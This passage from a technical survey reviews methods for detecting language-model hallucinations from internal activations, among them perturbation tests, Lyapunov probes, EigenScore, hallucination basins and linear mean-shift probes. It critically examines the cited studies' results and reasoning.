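Park and colleagues used more than 32 labeled answers, because they validated on another 100 labeled pairs and chose the layer separately for each dataset. They didn't test whether training on all 132 labels would work as well as generating pseudo-labels.

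Among the 128 answers selected on TruthfulQA, 95.3% of the pseudo-labels were correct. This fell to 81.8% for the largest selection tested. Deliberately flipping correct labels until 25% were wrong lowered the AUROC only from 0.842 to 0.813. But flipped labels are a mild test if they are scattered among answers of every kind, because scattered mistakes partly cancel out.

The more likely failure is mislabeling or discarding errors unlike those in the labeled examples, because the pseudo-label measures resemblance to those examples after the vector has shifted them. If the examples include invented names but no popular misconceptions, an answer repeating a misconception may land near the prototype for true answers and get a confident but wrong label. If it lands between the prototypes, the confidence filter discards it, and the probe never trains on that kind of error.

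## Measuring instability by perturbation and repeated sampling

The methods described so far depend on where an activation lies. A perturbation test instead measures how much the model's output changes when a researcher moves the activation slightly. The test needs neither labels nor a reference set, so it would be a convenient way to find hallucinations if the output changed more for false answers than for true ones. Some researchers argue that hallucinations arise where the model's output is unstable, while others argue that a hallucination is a stable state that the model enters easily and rarely leaves.

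### Nudging an activation

The basic test has three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt, and record the output and the activation *h* at one layer.
2. Add a small vector δ to *h* and let the remaining layers finish the computation.
3. Measure how far the output has moved, and divide by the size of the nudge.

In symbols, with *F* standing for all the layers after the chosen one,

sensitivity = ‖*F*(*h* + δ) − *F*(*h*)‖ / ‖δ‖

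Suppose the activation is a single number *x* and the output is tanh(20*x*). This curve is flat near −1 for most negative values of *x*, flat near 1 for most positive values, and very steep around 0. A nudge of 0.05 has no visible effect at *x* = 0.5, but at *x* = 0 it moves the output from 0 to 0.76, a sensitivity of about 15.

Suppose that an output near 1 means the model names Canberra as Australia's capital, and an output near −1 means it names Sydney. Both answers lie on plateaus, so a small perturbation changes neither. The test can find the steep part of the curve, where the model is close to switching answers, but it doesn't show which plateau corresponds to the correct answer.

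Sensitivity also overlaps with ordinary uncertainty. When a model chooses between two words, the probability of the first is *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*z*), where *z* is the first word's raw score minus the second's. Raising *z* by 1 increases *p* from 0.50 to 0.73, but only from 0.99 to 0.996. An answer that the model almost didn't choose will therefore look unstable even if its activation is otherwise unremarkable. A perturbation test is useful only if it provides information beyond the word probabilities, which the model computes anyway.

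### Stable regions

Real models have plateaus too. Janiak and colleagues ran the blending experiment described earlier on OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. They blended the last token's activation after the first layer and measured the change after the last layer.

In untrained models with random weights, the output changed almost in proportion to the blend. As training progressed, flat stretches appeared at both ends and the jump between them became steeper. The jump was also steeper in larger models, and it stopped steepening earlier in training in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

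The boundaries appear to separate prompts that need different continuations. The output jumped partway through the blend when one prompt ended in "was very" and the other in "was in", but changed gradually when the prompts ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust".

This work did not check whether outputs were true, so it doesn't connect boundaries with hallucination. It also makes such a connection harder to support, because the real activations are at the flat ends of the curve, while the steep part lies among blends that the model may never produce on its own. If false answers came from boundaries, the activations behind those answers would have to be among the minority that lie close to a boundary.

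Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) later studied where plateaus come from in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, again without measuring truth. They repeated the blending experiment on GPT-2 Large and recorded every layer after the blend. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the boundary. Holding the attention blocks' outputs fixed made little difference, but holding the feed-forward blocks' outputs fixed removed the plateaus. At the boundary, the feed-forward blocks became much more sensitive to their inputs.

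A sensitivity score depends on how many layers the perturbation passes through. A researcher who perturbs layer 5 for one group of answers and layer 25 for another would find a difference between the groups even if they were identical.

The direction of the nudge matters as well. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations toward a chosen direction without changing their length, and recorded the angle at which the later activation moved past a threshold. Some of their directions represented concepts. For gender, they averaged the differences between matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then tested mixtures of two directions and fitted the curve

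*a*^*p* + *b*^*p* = 1

where *a* and *b* are the movements along the two directions, each divided by the movement that breaks the plateau along that direction alone. If *p* = 2, the curve is a circle, and mixing the directions makes no difference. If *p* is larger, a mixture has to go farther than either pure direction.

For concept directions in Gemma-2-9B, the median *p* was 2.30, compared with 2.02 for random directions. At *p* = 2.3, an even mixture of two directions has to go 2^(1/2 − 1/2.3) times as far as either direction alone, or about 5% farther. The effect is small, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found *p* above 2 for concept directions in all six models they tested. They suggest that plateaus make a model less sensitive to interference between concepts, but acknowledge other explanations, such as a general tendency to pull unusual activations back toward typical ones. Because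 random noise mixes a great many directions, a test that uses it may miss instability along a direction that matters.

Some evidence suggests that perturbed activations are pulled back toward their usual path. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) moved activations to other positions in a PCA-reduced space and reports that they could drift back toward that path, depending on the layer and the new position. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), an injected vector faded over the following layers, and the activation's cosine similarity to its undisturbed version returned toward 1. A weak response to a perturbation may therefore mean only that later layers reduced its effect, which could happen as easily when the answer is false as when it is true.

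### Adding noise to the model

The most direct support for the instability view comes from an experiment that checked the answers. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-2-7B-chat 1,319 grade-school math problems. While the model worked on each problem, they added random noise between 0 and 0.07 to each number inside the feed-forward blocks of layers 20 to 32. They used the same noise in all these layers because independent noise might partly cancel out.

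The model answered each problem ten times with different noise, always choosing the most probable next token, so that only the noise could change the answer. Instability was measured as the entropy of the ten final answers, as in semantic entropy, except that answers were grouped if they were the same number rather than if they had the same meaning. A problem counted as hallucinated if the most common answer was wrong. Entropy was higher for those problems, so the model's wrong answers were less stable.

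Adding noise to ordinary random sampling also helped, raising the AUROC from 0.716 to 0.761 while the model's accuracy stayed at about 24%. The entropies from noise alone and sampling alone had a correlation of 0.58. Noise therefore provides some information that sampling doesn't, although the two overlap considerably.

Arithmetic errors are relatively easy to detect through instability, however, because each problem has many possible wrong answers, and a model that can't solve it will tend to vary its answers. If a question concerns a popular misconception, the model has read the same wrong answer many times and may repeat it consistently. Liu and colleagues report improvements on factual questions too, but an average over a dataset can improve while the most stable errors remain undetected.

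A related approach disturbs the prompt instead of the activation. *Shaking to Reveal* (2025) asks a model to judge its own answer with and without a learned "noise prompt", then measures the change in its confidence or in its intermediate activations. This difference is meant to cancel out any general bias in the model's judgments, such as a tendency to rate every answer as true.

### Lyapunov Probes

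Luan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*, turn the instability view into a trained detector. The name comes from Aleksandr Lyapunov, a mathematician who studied whether a disturbed system returns to its resting state. They divide activation space into three zones:

- Stable knowledge: the model answers correctly, and small disturbances don't change the answer.
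- Stable unknown: the model lacks the information and consistently declines to answer.
- Unstable boundary: the answer can change abruptly, and most hallucinations occur.

The scheme has no zone for an answer that is both stable and false, such as a misconception the model repeats every time. Luan and colleagues assume that such answers are rare, and the usefulness of their approach depends on that assumption.

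The probe takes activations from an early, a middle and a late layer, along with a number δ that gives the size of a disturbance. It outputs a confidence *V* between 0 and 1 that the model's answer is correct. The disturbances come from swapping words, inserting random tokens, changing sentence structure or adding random noise to the activations. δ is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the original and disturbed activations.

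Training minimizes two losses. The first is the usual one for a classifier, calculated on undisturbed activations:

−[*y* ln *V* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *V*)]

where *y* is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't. The method is therefore fully supervised, because every training example needs a label. The second loss penalizes the probe whenever its confidence rises with the size of the disturbance:

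max(0, ∂*V*/∂δ)

If *V* rises from 0.60 to 0.64 as δ goes from 0.1 to 0.2, the slope and the penalty are both 0.4. If *V* falls or stays level, the penalty is 0. Luan and colleagues train with the first loss alone, then gradually add the second.

The paper scores the probes by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of positive cases, rather than the 0.5 it gives for AUROC, so the two measures aren't comparable. On Llama-3-8B, the Lyapunov probe scored 86.46 on TriviaQA, compared with 78.82 for a plain probe. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the scores were 80.00 and 79.26. Across four language models, the average gain was 5.5 points on TriviaQA and 0.3 on MMLU. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, the plain probe did slightly better for one model. The paper reports an average improvement of 6.2%, but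 the improvement calculated from its results table is 2.3 points, or about 3.4% in relative terms.

Luan and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. These are the TriviaQA scores:

| Version | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-3-4B | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain probe | 75.99 | 78.82 | 74.47 | 63.27 |
| Full Lyapunov probe | 83.09 | 86.46 | 79.47 | 65.52 |
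| Without the second loss | 78.13 | 82.86 | 74.19 | 62.48 |
| Without disturbed examples | 82.41 | 82.35 | 79.92 | 65.65 |
| With one layer instead of three | 77.34 | 82.16 | 77.59 | 60.50 |

The second loss clearly helps, since performance drops by 3 to 5 points without it. If the probe worked by learning how activations react to disturbances, removing the disturbed examples should also hurt. But doing so lowered performance by 4 points for Llama-3-8B and less than 1 for Llama-2-7B, and slightly improved it for the other two models. The second loss may instead reduce overfitting, as many added penalties do. Using several layers matters about as much as the second loss, and it has no particular connection with stability.

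Luan and colleagues plot the probe's average confidence against the size of the disturbance as evidence that the probe has captured stability. For Qwen-3-4B, confidence falls smoothly from 0.80 to 0.50, while the plain probes' confidence moves erratically. But the second loss trained the probe to produce this smooth decline. The probe also receives δ as an input, so it could lower its confidence as δ grows without using the activation. And the plot shows the probe's confidence, not the language model's output. The three zones imply that the model's own false answers change more than its true ones under the same disturbance, but Luan and colleagues do not report whether they do.

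Their transfer test has a similar gap. A Lyapunov probe trained on TriviaQA for Llama-3-8B scored 67.65 on CoQA, compared with 81.28 for one trained on CoQA. They interpret the remaining accuracy as evidence that knowledge boundaries look alike everywhere, but they did not transfer the plain probe for comparison.

### EigenScore

Sampling several answers is also a kind of perturbation, because each randomly chosen token slightly changes how the model continues. Semantic entropy measures the effect in the text. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced EigenScore, which measures the effect in the activations and so doesn't need a second model to decide which answers mean the same thing.

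Chen and colleagues sample *K* = 10 answers to a question and take each answer's last-token activation from the middle layer. They put these activations side by side as the columns of a matrix *Z* and calculate

Σ = *Z*ᵀ*JZ*

where *J* subtracts from each activation the average of its own coordinates. Σ is a *K* × *K* covariance matrix, and each entry measures how closely two of the answers' activations align. The score is

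EigenScore = (1/*K*) ln det(Σ + α*I*) = (1/*K*)(ln λ₁ + … + ln λ*ₖ*)

where the λs are the eigenvalues of Σ + α*I*, and α = 0.001 keeps them above zero. An eigenvalue here is the amount of spread along one independent direction. Answers with different meanings spread out in many directions, so most eigenvalues are sizable and the score is high. When all the answers are alike, one eigenvalue is large, the others are close to α, and their logarithms pull the score down.

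For two answers whose centered activations have length 1 and cosine similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are 1 + *s* + α and 1 − *s* + α. The score is about 0 if *s* = 0, −0.83 if *s* = 0.9, and −3.11 if the activations are identical.

Two answers of "Sydney" would therefore score the same as two answers of "Canberra", so EigenScore misses repeated errors just as semantic entropy does.

Chen and colleagues try to reduce this problem by clipping the highest and lowest 0.2% of values for each neuron in the second-to-last layer, using limits based on 3,000 recent tokens. They suspect that extreme values make the model overconfident, so clipping them might keep it from repeating the same false answer. This can help only if correct answers stay consistent when the values are clipped.

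Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common these repeated errors are. They had models answer each question once by choosing the most probable token at each step, and 15 more times with random sampling. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. On a set of science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors, which instability can't reveal, therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

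For Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy separated inconsistent errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.882, but only 0.461 for self-consistent errors. This drop follows almost directly from the definition of self-consistent errors, which vary little between samples. The drop for a labeled probe on the model's activations, from 0.925 to 0.792, is more informative. Self-consistent errors are also harder to recognize from activations, but the activations still contain information, other than variation between samples, that separates many of them from correct answers.

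### Hallucination Basins

*Hallucination Basins* takes the opposite view from Luan and colleagues. It defines a basin as the ball described earlier, around the average activation for inputs such as "Hello". Inside the ball, the output no longer depends on the prompt. The definition also requires that an activation entering the ball stay there in later layers.

Contraction would keep the activation in the basin. In a contracting layer, an activation's distance from the center is at most *c* times its distance in the previous layer, where *c* is less than 1. With *c* = 0.8, ten such layers reduce the distance to at most about 11% of its starting value. Most of the information that distinguished one prompt from another would then be gone, and the model would default to a generic answer. Slightly perturbing an activation deep inside the basin would have very little effect.

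The paper predicts that basins depend on the task. A question with a single right answer should have one compact basin, clearly separate from the correct answers. Summaries have many acceptable versions, so correct and hallucinated activations should overlap. Misconceptions should form several basins that are hard to tell from correct memories. The main test compares each answer's activation with the average activations of correct and hallucinated answers, and gives these AUROCs:

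| Model | HaluEval questions | MuSiQue | HaluEval summaries | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.983 | 1.000 | 0.681 | 0.741 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.986 | 1.000 | 0.669 | 0.771 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.984 | 1.000 | 0.663 | 0.738 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.727 | 0.912 | 0.508 | 0.607 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.571 | not tested | not tested | 0.944 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.704 | not tested | not tested | 0.939 |

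The four smaller models fit the prediction. The order reverses in the two larger models, where misconceptions are almost perfectly separable and short factual questions are much less so. The paper's discussion nonetheless describes performance on TruthfulQA as close to random for all models.

The perfect scores on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, are the most suspicious. They come from layers 1 to 3, where the model has done very little processing. Checking a multi-step answer should take more processing than that, and no model is likely to do it without mistakes. A difference between the text of the true and false answers is a more plausible explanation. The paper describes its activations as coming from the model's own generation, but its MuSiQue prompt already contains an answer. If the false answers usually end in a different kind of token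 from the true ones, or have a different format, an early layer could separate them perfectly. A classifier that sees only the answer's text would test this explanation.

The definition places the center at the average activation for uninformative prompts, which can be calculated without labels, but the experiments use the average activations of answers labeled correct and answers labeled hallucinated. That makes the detector an ordinary supervised classifier, and its AUROC shows only that the two labeled groups have different averages. The results in the table could be the same even if the activations for false answers were far from those for uninformative prompts such as "Hello".

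The paper's test of cause and effect is partly circular. The paper shifts activations toward the average hallucinated activation and reports that the probability of hallucination rises. But that probability comes from a classifier trained to separate hallucinated activations from the others, so the shift would raise it whether or not the model wrote anything false. The paper also applies the shift while the model is writing, on five prompts, but scores the results with the same classifier instead of checking the text.

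The theory has gaps too. One theorem gives a lower bound on how widely correct activations spread compared with hallucinated ones:

variance of correct / variance of hallucinated ≥ *C* log(*A* + 1)

where *A* is the number of valid answers and *C* is a constant that depends on the model. The ratio should therefore be greatest for summaries, which have a practically unlimited number of valid answers. The measurements go the other way. For Llama-3.2-1B, the ratio was 4.55 on HaluEval's questions and 10.00 on MuSiQue, but only 1.45 on summaries.

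A separate lemma, meant to guarantee that correct answers rarely fall inside a basin, is false. It states that if their average distance from the center is at least *R*, the chance of one lying within a smaller distance *r* of the center is at most *r*/*R*. Suppose the distance is 0 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1. The average is 10, so the lemma puts the chance of being within 1 of the center at no more than 0.1, but the actual chance is 0.9. The proof relies on Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can be much larger than its average, but not how often it can be much smaller.

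A basin could still exist, but neither the lemma nor the AUROCs establish one.

### Trajectory commitment

In Akarlar's experiment, copying activations between runs spoiled correct answers much more often than it repaired false ones. This is better evidence for stability because the runs being compared share a prompt, but the results depend heavily on a few trials. At layer 20, on the first token the model wrote, an activation from a hallucinated run spoiled 87.5% of correct runs. Akarlar reports that an activation from a correct run repaired 29.2% of hallucinated runs, compared with 10.4% correct answers when the model started again without a copied activation.

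Akarlar ran this same repair in three series of 24 trials each, and it succeeded in 3, 5 and 7 trials (12.5%, 20.8% and 29.2%). The rate of spoiled runs also varied, from 87.5% in one series to between 58% and 67% in the others. Akarlar infers that leaving a hallucination takes sustained intervention, because patching four tokens in a row repaired 33.3% of runs, compared with 12.5% for one token. But a single patch repaired 29.2% in another series, so most of that increase could be chance.

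The larger problem is that the 87.5% figure has no baseline, because the 10.4% baseline applies only to repairs. Some of the "spoiled" runs might have gone wrong anyway. Akarlar didn't measure how often a correct run goes wrong when the model continues from the same token without a patch, or with an activation from another correct run. Across the 27 prompts that produced both kinds of answer, about 55% of ordinary samples were hallucinated. The rate was probably higher for the eight prompts in the patching experiment, given how few of their fresh samples were correct. A correct run should go wrong less often than a fresh sample because it has already started with a suitable token, but nobody knows how much less.

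The rest of the data suggests that each view is right about a different kind of hallucination. When a prompt contained a false premise, such as the Amazon flowing through Europe, the model usually accepted the premise in some samples and rejected it in others. Of the 22 prompts that mentioned an invented person, place or theory, 9 produced a hallucination in every sample. A perturbation test might flag the hallucinations caused by false premises, but would probably miss many of those about invented things.

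The two views could also both be right, because a hallucination could begin at an unstable point and become stable a word later. When asked for the capital of Myanmar, the model sometimes wrote Naypyidaw, which is correct, and more often Yangon. Before the first word, a small change could lead to either answer. After writing "Yangon", the model went on to describe Yangon as the country's largest city. In 23 of 25 prompts that Akarlar analyzed, the model's predictions for the next word differed clearly between correct and hallucinated runs after just the first token. Two researchers who perturbed different tokens could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same answer.

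### Measurements that could settle the dispute

A direct test would start with answers that the model wrote and someone checked. The researcher would perturb true and false answers at the same layer and token, using the same relative size and set of directions. Using prompts that sometimes lead to a true answer and sometimes to a false one would rule out differences in topic and difficulty. The outputs for false answers would move farther than those for true answers if false answers came from unstable regions, and less far if they came from basins.

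The test should report results separately for self-consistent and inconsistent errors. Inconsistent errors vary between samples by definition, so a dataset with many of them will favor the instability view, while one full of misconceptions will favor the other view. The test should also compare answers to which the model gave similar probabilities. Otherwise, the results may only confirm that uncertain answers are easier to change.

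The researcher should then read the new answers as well as measure how much the output changed. If a nudge changes "Sydney" to "Melbourne", the answer is unstable but the model is still wrong, whereas a change to "Canberra" suggests that the model was close to giving the correct answer.

Testing for a basin requires different measurements. The basin's center should be computed from uninformative prompts, as the definition states, and false answers should lie closer to it than true ones. If the activation is inside the basin, switching to a different question should leave the output unchanged. For trajectory commitment, the priority is to rerun the patching experiment on many more prompts and to add two controls, unpatched continuations of correct runs and patches from one correct run to another. If the control runs give wrong answers almost as often as runs patched with a hallucinated activation,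 the asymmetry mostly results from how often the model hallucinates on those prompts.

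## Supervised classifiers and the shape of the signal they find

Tan and colleagues trained their probe on labels, so it didn't rely on assumptions about density, distance or stability. This let it catch many of the errors that a model repeated in every sample. With enough labels, a researcher can fit the boundary between true and false answers directly, then examine what it responds to.

### A dividing plane

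A linear probe scores an activation using a direction *w* and a constant *b*:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

Logistic regression, the usual version, turns the score into a probability of hallucination with the same formula as contrast-consistent search. With *w* = (0.6, 0.8) and *b* = −1, the activation (3, 1) scores 1.6, which gives a probability of 0.83. The activation (0, 0) scores −1, which gives 0.27.

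The activations that score exactly 0 form a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more. Changing the threshold moves the boundary without tilting it. The region on the hallucination side extends indefinitely, so it includes points far from any training activation, where there is little reason to trust the probe's classification.

Fitting the probe means choosing *w* and *b* to minimize

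classification loss + λ‖*w*‖²

The classification loss has the same form as the first loss for Lyapunov probes. The other term, called L2 regularization, penalizes large weights. Without it, a probe with thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in the training data.

*Grounding Probes* reports that a probe on the 5,120 activation values from Qwen2.5-14B reached an AUROC of 0.9995 on its 15,090 training answers but only 0.801 on new ones. A stronger penalty raised the AUROC on new answers to about 0.90. Compressing the activations to 512 principal components before fitting instead raised it to 0.894.

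### SAPLMA

SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 classifier, is a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, so it can learn a nonlinear boundary. Their dataset contained 6,084 true and false statements about six topics. In each run, they trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing facts about the test topic.

Activations from layer 20 of OPT-6.7B's 32 layers worked best, with an average accuracy of 71.0%, compared with 64.5% for the last layer. Accuracy at layer 20 ranged from 60.6% on animals to 81.3% on cities. The same classifier network reached only 54.3% with sentence vectors from BERT, and asking OPT directly, with a few labeled examples in the prompt, did no better. With Llama 2 7B, SAPLMA's average accuracy rose to 83%.

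Holding out a topic doesn't remove every shortcut. The classifier could still learn to recognize mismatched pairs of words, such as "Surrey" and "Kenya", in the training topics and do the same in the held-out topic.

### The mean-shift study

Later detectors were more elaborate, and Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, asked whether the signal requires that complexity. They had Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B read true and false answers instead of writing their own, which is called teacher forcing. The answers came from TruthfulQA (4,135 examples), the dialogue part of HaluEval (20,000) and FaithDial, another dialogue dataset (5,848). Lee and colleagues recorded the last token's activation and tested each probe on examples left out of its training.

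The mean shift is the average hallucinated activation minus the average correct one:

δ = μ₁ − μ₀

These are the average AUROCs over the nine combinations of model and dataset, each at its best layer:

| Information given to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along the mean shift only | 0.834 |
| Mean shift and four other directions | 0.891 |
| Whole activation, no penalty on weights | 0.928 |
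| Whole activation, L2 penalty | 0.952 |
| Whole activation after removing the mean shift | 0.499 |

A short formula shows what 0.834 means. Suppose the scores in both groups follow normal curves of equal width, with averages *d* standard deviations apart. Subtract a random correct answer's score from a random hallucination's score. The difference is also normal, with an average of *d* and a standard deviation of √2, because the two variances add. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

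AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *z*. For *d* = 1.37, this is Φ(0.969), or about 0.83. The groups still overlap a lot at that distance, and a cutoff midway between them would misclassify about a quarter of each. An AUROC of 0.952 corresponds to a separation of about 2.35 standard deviations, and the midway cutoff would then misclassify about 12%.

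Lee and colleagues measured an average separation of 1.52 along the mean shift, for which the formula predicts 0.86. Their scores weren't normally distributed, which may explain the difference.

The better probe also reduces each activation to a single number, but along a different direction, which can separate true and false answers better than the mean shift. For example, suppose a true answer sits at (−1 + *n*, *n*) and a false one at (1 + *n*, *n*), where the noise *n* is 2 or −2 with equal probability. The mean shift is (2, 0), so it points along the first coordinate. True answers have first coordinates of 1 and −3, and false ones have 3 and −1, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. The second coordinate contains only noise, so its AUROC is 0.5. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels the noise and separates the two groups perfectly.

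Linear discriminant analysis looks for this kind of correction. Its direction is

*w* = Σ⁻¹δ

where Σ is the covariance matrix within the groups. With shrinkage to stabilize Σ, it reached 0.920, closing 73% of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952. Lee and colleagues conclude that the gap comes mainly from the difficulty of estimating the covariance. But the 0.834 projection doesn't estimate a covariance at all, although their tables label it "Fisher", the name of the method that does. The result seems to show instead that correlations between coordinates contain useful information, which the mean shift ignores.

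A nonlinear decision boundary did not meaningfully improve performance. A neural network with 256 hidden units scored within 0.002 of the regularized linear probe in all nine combinations. SAPLMA averaged 0.919 on the same activations.

The absolute scores may be somewhat inflated. Lee and colleagues balanced the test groups by label, but they don't describe keeping all the answers to one question in the same group. TruthfulQA has several answers per question, so a probe could do well on a test answer because it resembles a training answer to the same question.

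### Why removing the direction gives 0.5

Lee and colleagues cite the drop to 0.499 as confirmation that the mean shift is necessary. But for a linear probe, this result follows almost entirely from the procedure. δ is the difference between the two group averages, so subtracting each activation's component along δ makes the averages equal.

*LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing information from activations, proves that if two groups of answers have the same average activation, no linear probe can have a lower expected loss than a constant guess. This holds for every convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression. Whatever its weights, a linear probe gives both groups the same average score. Because the loss is convex, each group's average loss is at least as large as the loss at that average score, so the probe could do at least as well by giving every answer that score.

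Lee and colleagues calculated δ on the same training answers they used to fit the probe, so the averages matched exactly on those answers and the best weights were all zero. The AUROC would have dropped to about 0.5 even if the labels had marked something unrelated to hallucination, such as whether an answer contained the letter *q*.

The theorem doesn't apply to nonlinear classifiers, which can separate two groups that have the same average but differ in spread or shape. Training one on the activations after removing δ would test whether any signal remained. Lee and colleagues don't report that experiment, but their neural network didn't beat the linear probe on whole activations, which makes a large nonlinear signal unlikely.

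The signal also isn't confined to a few neurons. A probe on 200 selected neurons reached 0.933, and even a probe on 100 randomly chosen neurons reached 0.840.

### A small share of the variance

The mean-shift direction accounted for less than 3% of the total variance in the activations. Truth accounts for even less, because activations also vary along that direction within each group. For equally large groups 1.37 standard deviations apart, the difference between the groups makes up about a third of the variance along that direction, or less than 1% of the total. K-means and HaloScope's membership score favor large variance, so they can easily miss a difference this small.

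Lee and colleagues compared ways of choosing five directions on TruthfulQA, using a classifier trained on labels to make the final decision. Singular value decomposition (SVD), which picks the directions of largest variance, reached 0.795. Partial least squares discriminant analysis (PLS-DA), which picks the directions that vary most closely with the labels, starting with the mean difference, reached 0.926. The same table lists 0.893 for the mean difference alone, which conflicts with the figures of 0.815 to 0.823 elsewhere in the paper.

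The advantage of seeking the mean depends on how many directions the researcher keeps. With 100 directions, SVD reached 0.925, almost the same as PLS-DA with five. Most of the signal therefore lies in the 100 directions of greatest variance, where a classifier trained with labels can find it. An unsupervised method has to select the relevant directions without labels. HaloScope, which is unsupervised, averaged only 0.606 on these activations, though Du and colleagues designed it for answers that the model writes itself.

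In *HARP*, Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025) look for the signal in a different set of neglected directions. They analyze the matrix that converts the final activation into a score for each possible next token, and keep the roughly 5% of directions that affect those scores least. A small network trained on these directions with labeled examples reached an AUROC of 0.881 on TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.686 for randomly selected directions.

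However, their test set included all the questions for which none of ten candidate answers was right, and the training set excluded them. Nearly every answer to those questions is false, so a detector could score well partly by recognizing unfamiliar questions.

### A different direction for each dataset

Lee and colleagues found that the mean shifts from different datasets were nearly orthogonal, which is evidence against a single signature of hallucination. The shifts had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.12, higher than the 0.013 expected for random directions but far too low for one dataset's direction to replace another's. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) also reports nearly orthogonal directions for different tasks, and offers this as the reason probes fail to transfer.

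A few labels from the new dataset don't fix the drop in performance. When Lee and colleagues adapted Mistral-7B probes using 500 examples from the target dataset, the average AUROC was 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes originally trained on that dataset. Most of the loss remained, although the paper describes the result as rapid recovery.

One explanation is that the datasets contain different kinds of hallucination. Repeating a misconception may involve different processing from contradicting a document, so the two could shift activations in different directions. Lee and colleagues favor this explanation because when they split TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories, the mean shifts of the halves had a similarity of 0.85.

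The other explanation is that each probe learns surface cues specific to its dataset, such as recurring phrasing in the false answers. The split doesn't rule this out, because both halves of TruthfulQA would share that phrasing, so probes trained on them would be similar under either explanation.

Two of the study's other results fit the surface-cue explanation better. The mean shifts for HaluEval's dialogues and FaithDial were the least alike for all three models, with similarities of 0.075 to 0.098. Under the first explanation, one might expect them to be the most alike, because both test replies in conversation.

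Lee and colleagues also ran a pilot in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote its own answers to 817 TruthfulQA questions. The mean shift from the ready-made answers detected the model's own errors at about chance (AUROC 0.477), and its similarity to the mean shift from the model's own answers was −0.095. Although the questions still targeted misconceptions, the direction changed almost completely when the model wrote the answers. Some of this change may come from the difference between reading an answer and writing one, so the pilot doesn't prove that the original probe relied on wording.

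*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) gives an example of true and hallucinated activations whose averages differ for superficial reasons. In several combinations of model and dataset, the distance between the two averages, relative to the groups' spread, was greatest in very early layers, where token identity dominates and the two groups still overlap heavily.

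Lee and colleagues argue that their mean shift is more than an artifact. Answer length alone reached an AUROC of at most 0.610, so length isn't the main cue, but they don't test a classifier based on the wording. The same pattern appears in three models, but wording cues could still explain it because all three processed the same text.

Lee and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from steering, or adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. On multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions, moving one model's activations along the mean shift changed accuracy by up to 5.8 percentage points, more than any of ten random directions did. According to the paper's formulas, accuracy improved when activations moved toward the hallucinated average, so one of the signs must be wrong. They describe the experiment as a pilot.

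### Reading a second model's activations

Probing the model that wrote an answer requires access to its activations, which may be private. An observer probe instead uses the activations of a second model, the observer, as it processes the finished text.

In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2 models a passage followed by a continuation and fitted a logistic regression to the activation at the final full stop. For news articles, GPT-4.1-mini wrote continuations that either stuck to the source or added an invented detail. A third dataset, ContraTales, contains short stories with contradictory endings, such as a bald character going for a haircut.

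The probes were scored by F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations with the share of hallucinations that are flagged, and has a maximum of 1. The probe reached 0.97 to 0.99 on news. On ContraTales, it reached 0.75 with the 9-billion-parameter observer and 0.84 with the 27-billion-parameter one. *Do transformers notice their own mistakes?* (Jayasekara, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reports that a probe trained on one news collection kept an F1 above 0.90 on the other. This is a narrow test of transfer because both collections contained the same kind of artificial error.

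The direction may partly measure repetition. When O'Neill and colleagues ran the probe on a million unrelated pieces of text, those with the lowest hallucination scores consistently contained repeated phrases. When they steered a small Gemma model strongly against the direction, it hallucinated in 35% of summaries and repeated itself in 84%. When they steered it the other way, it hallucinated in 86% and repeated itself in under 5%. A faithful summary tends to reuse the source's content, while an invented detail is new, so a probe trained on these examples could learn to detect novelty.

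O'Neill and colleagues also trained the observer further on 1,000 correct ContraTales endings, which raised the 9-billion-parameter model's F1 from 0.75 to 0.89. If half of the dataset's 2,000 examples are correct, the observer had already been trained on the correct endings used in the test, and the probe might have been separating familiar from unfamiliar text.

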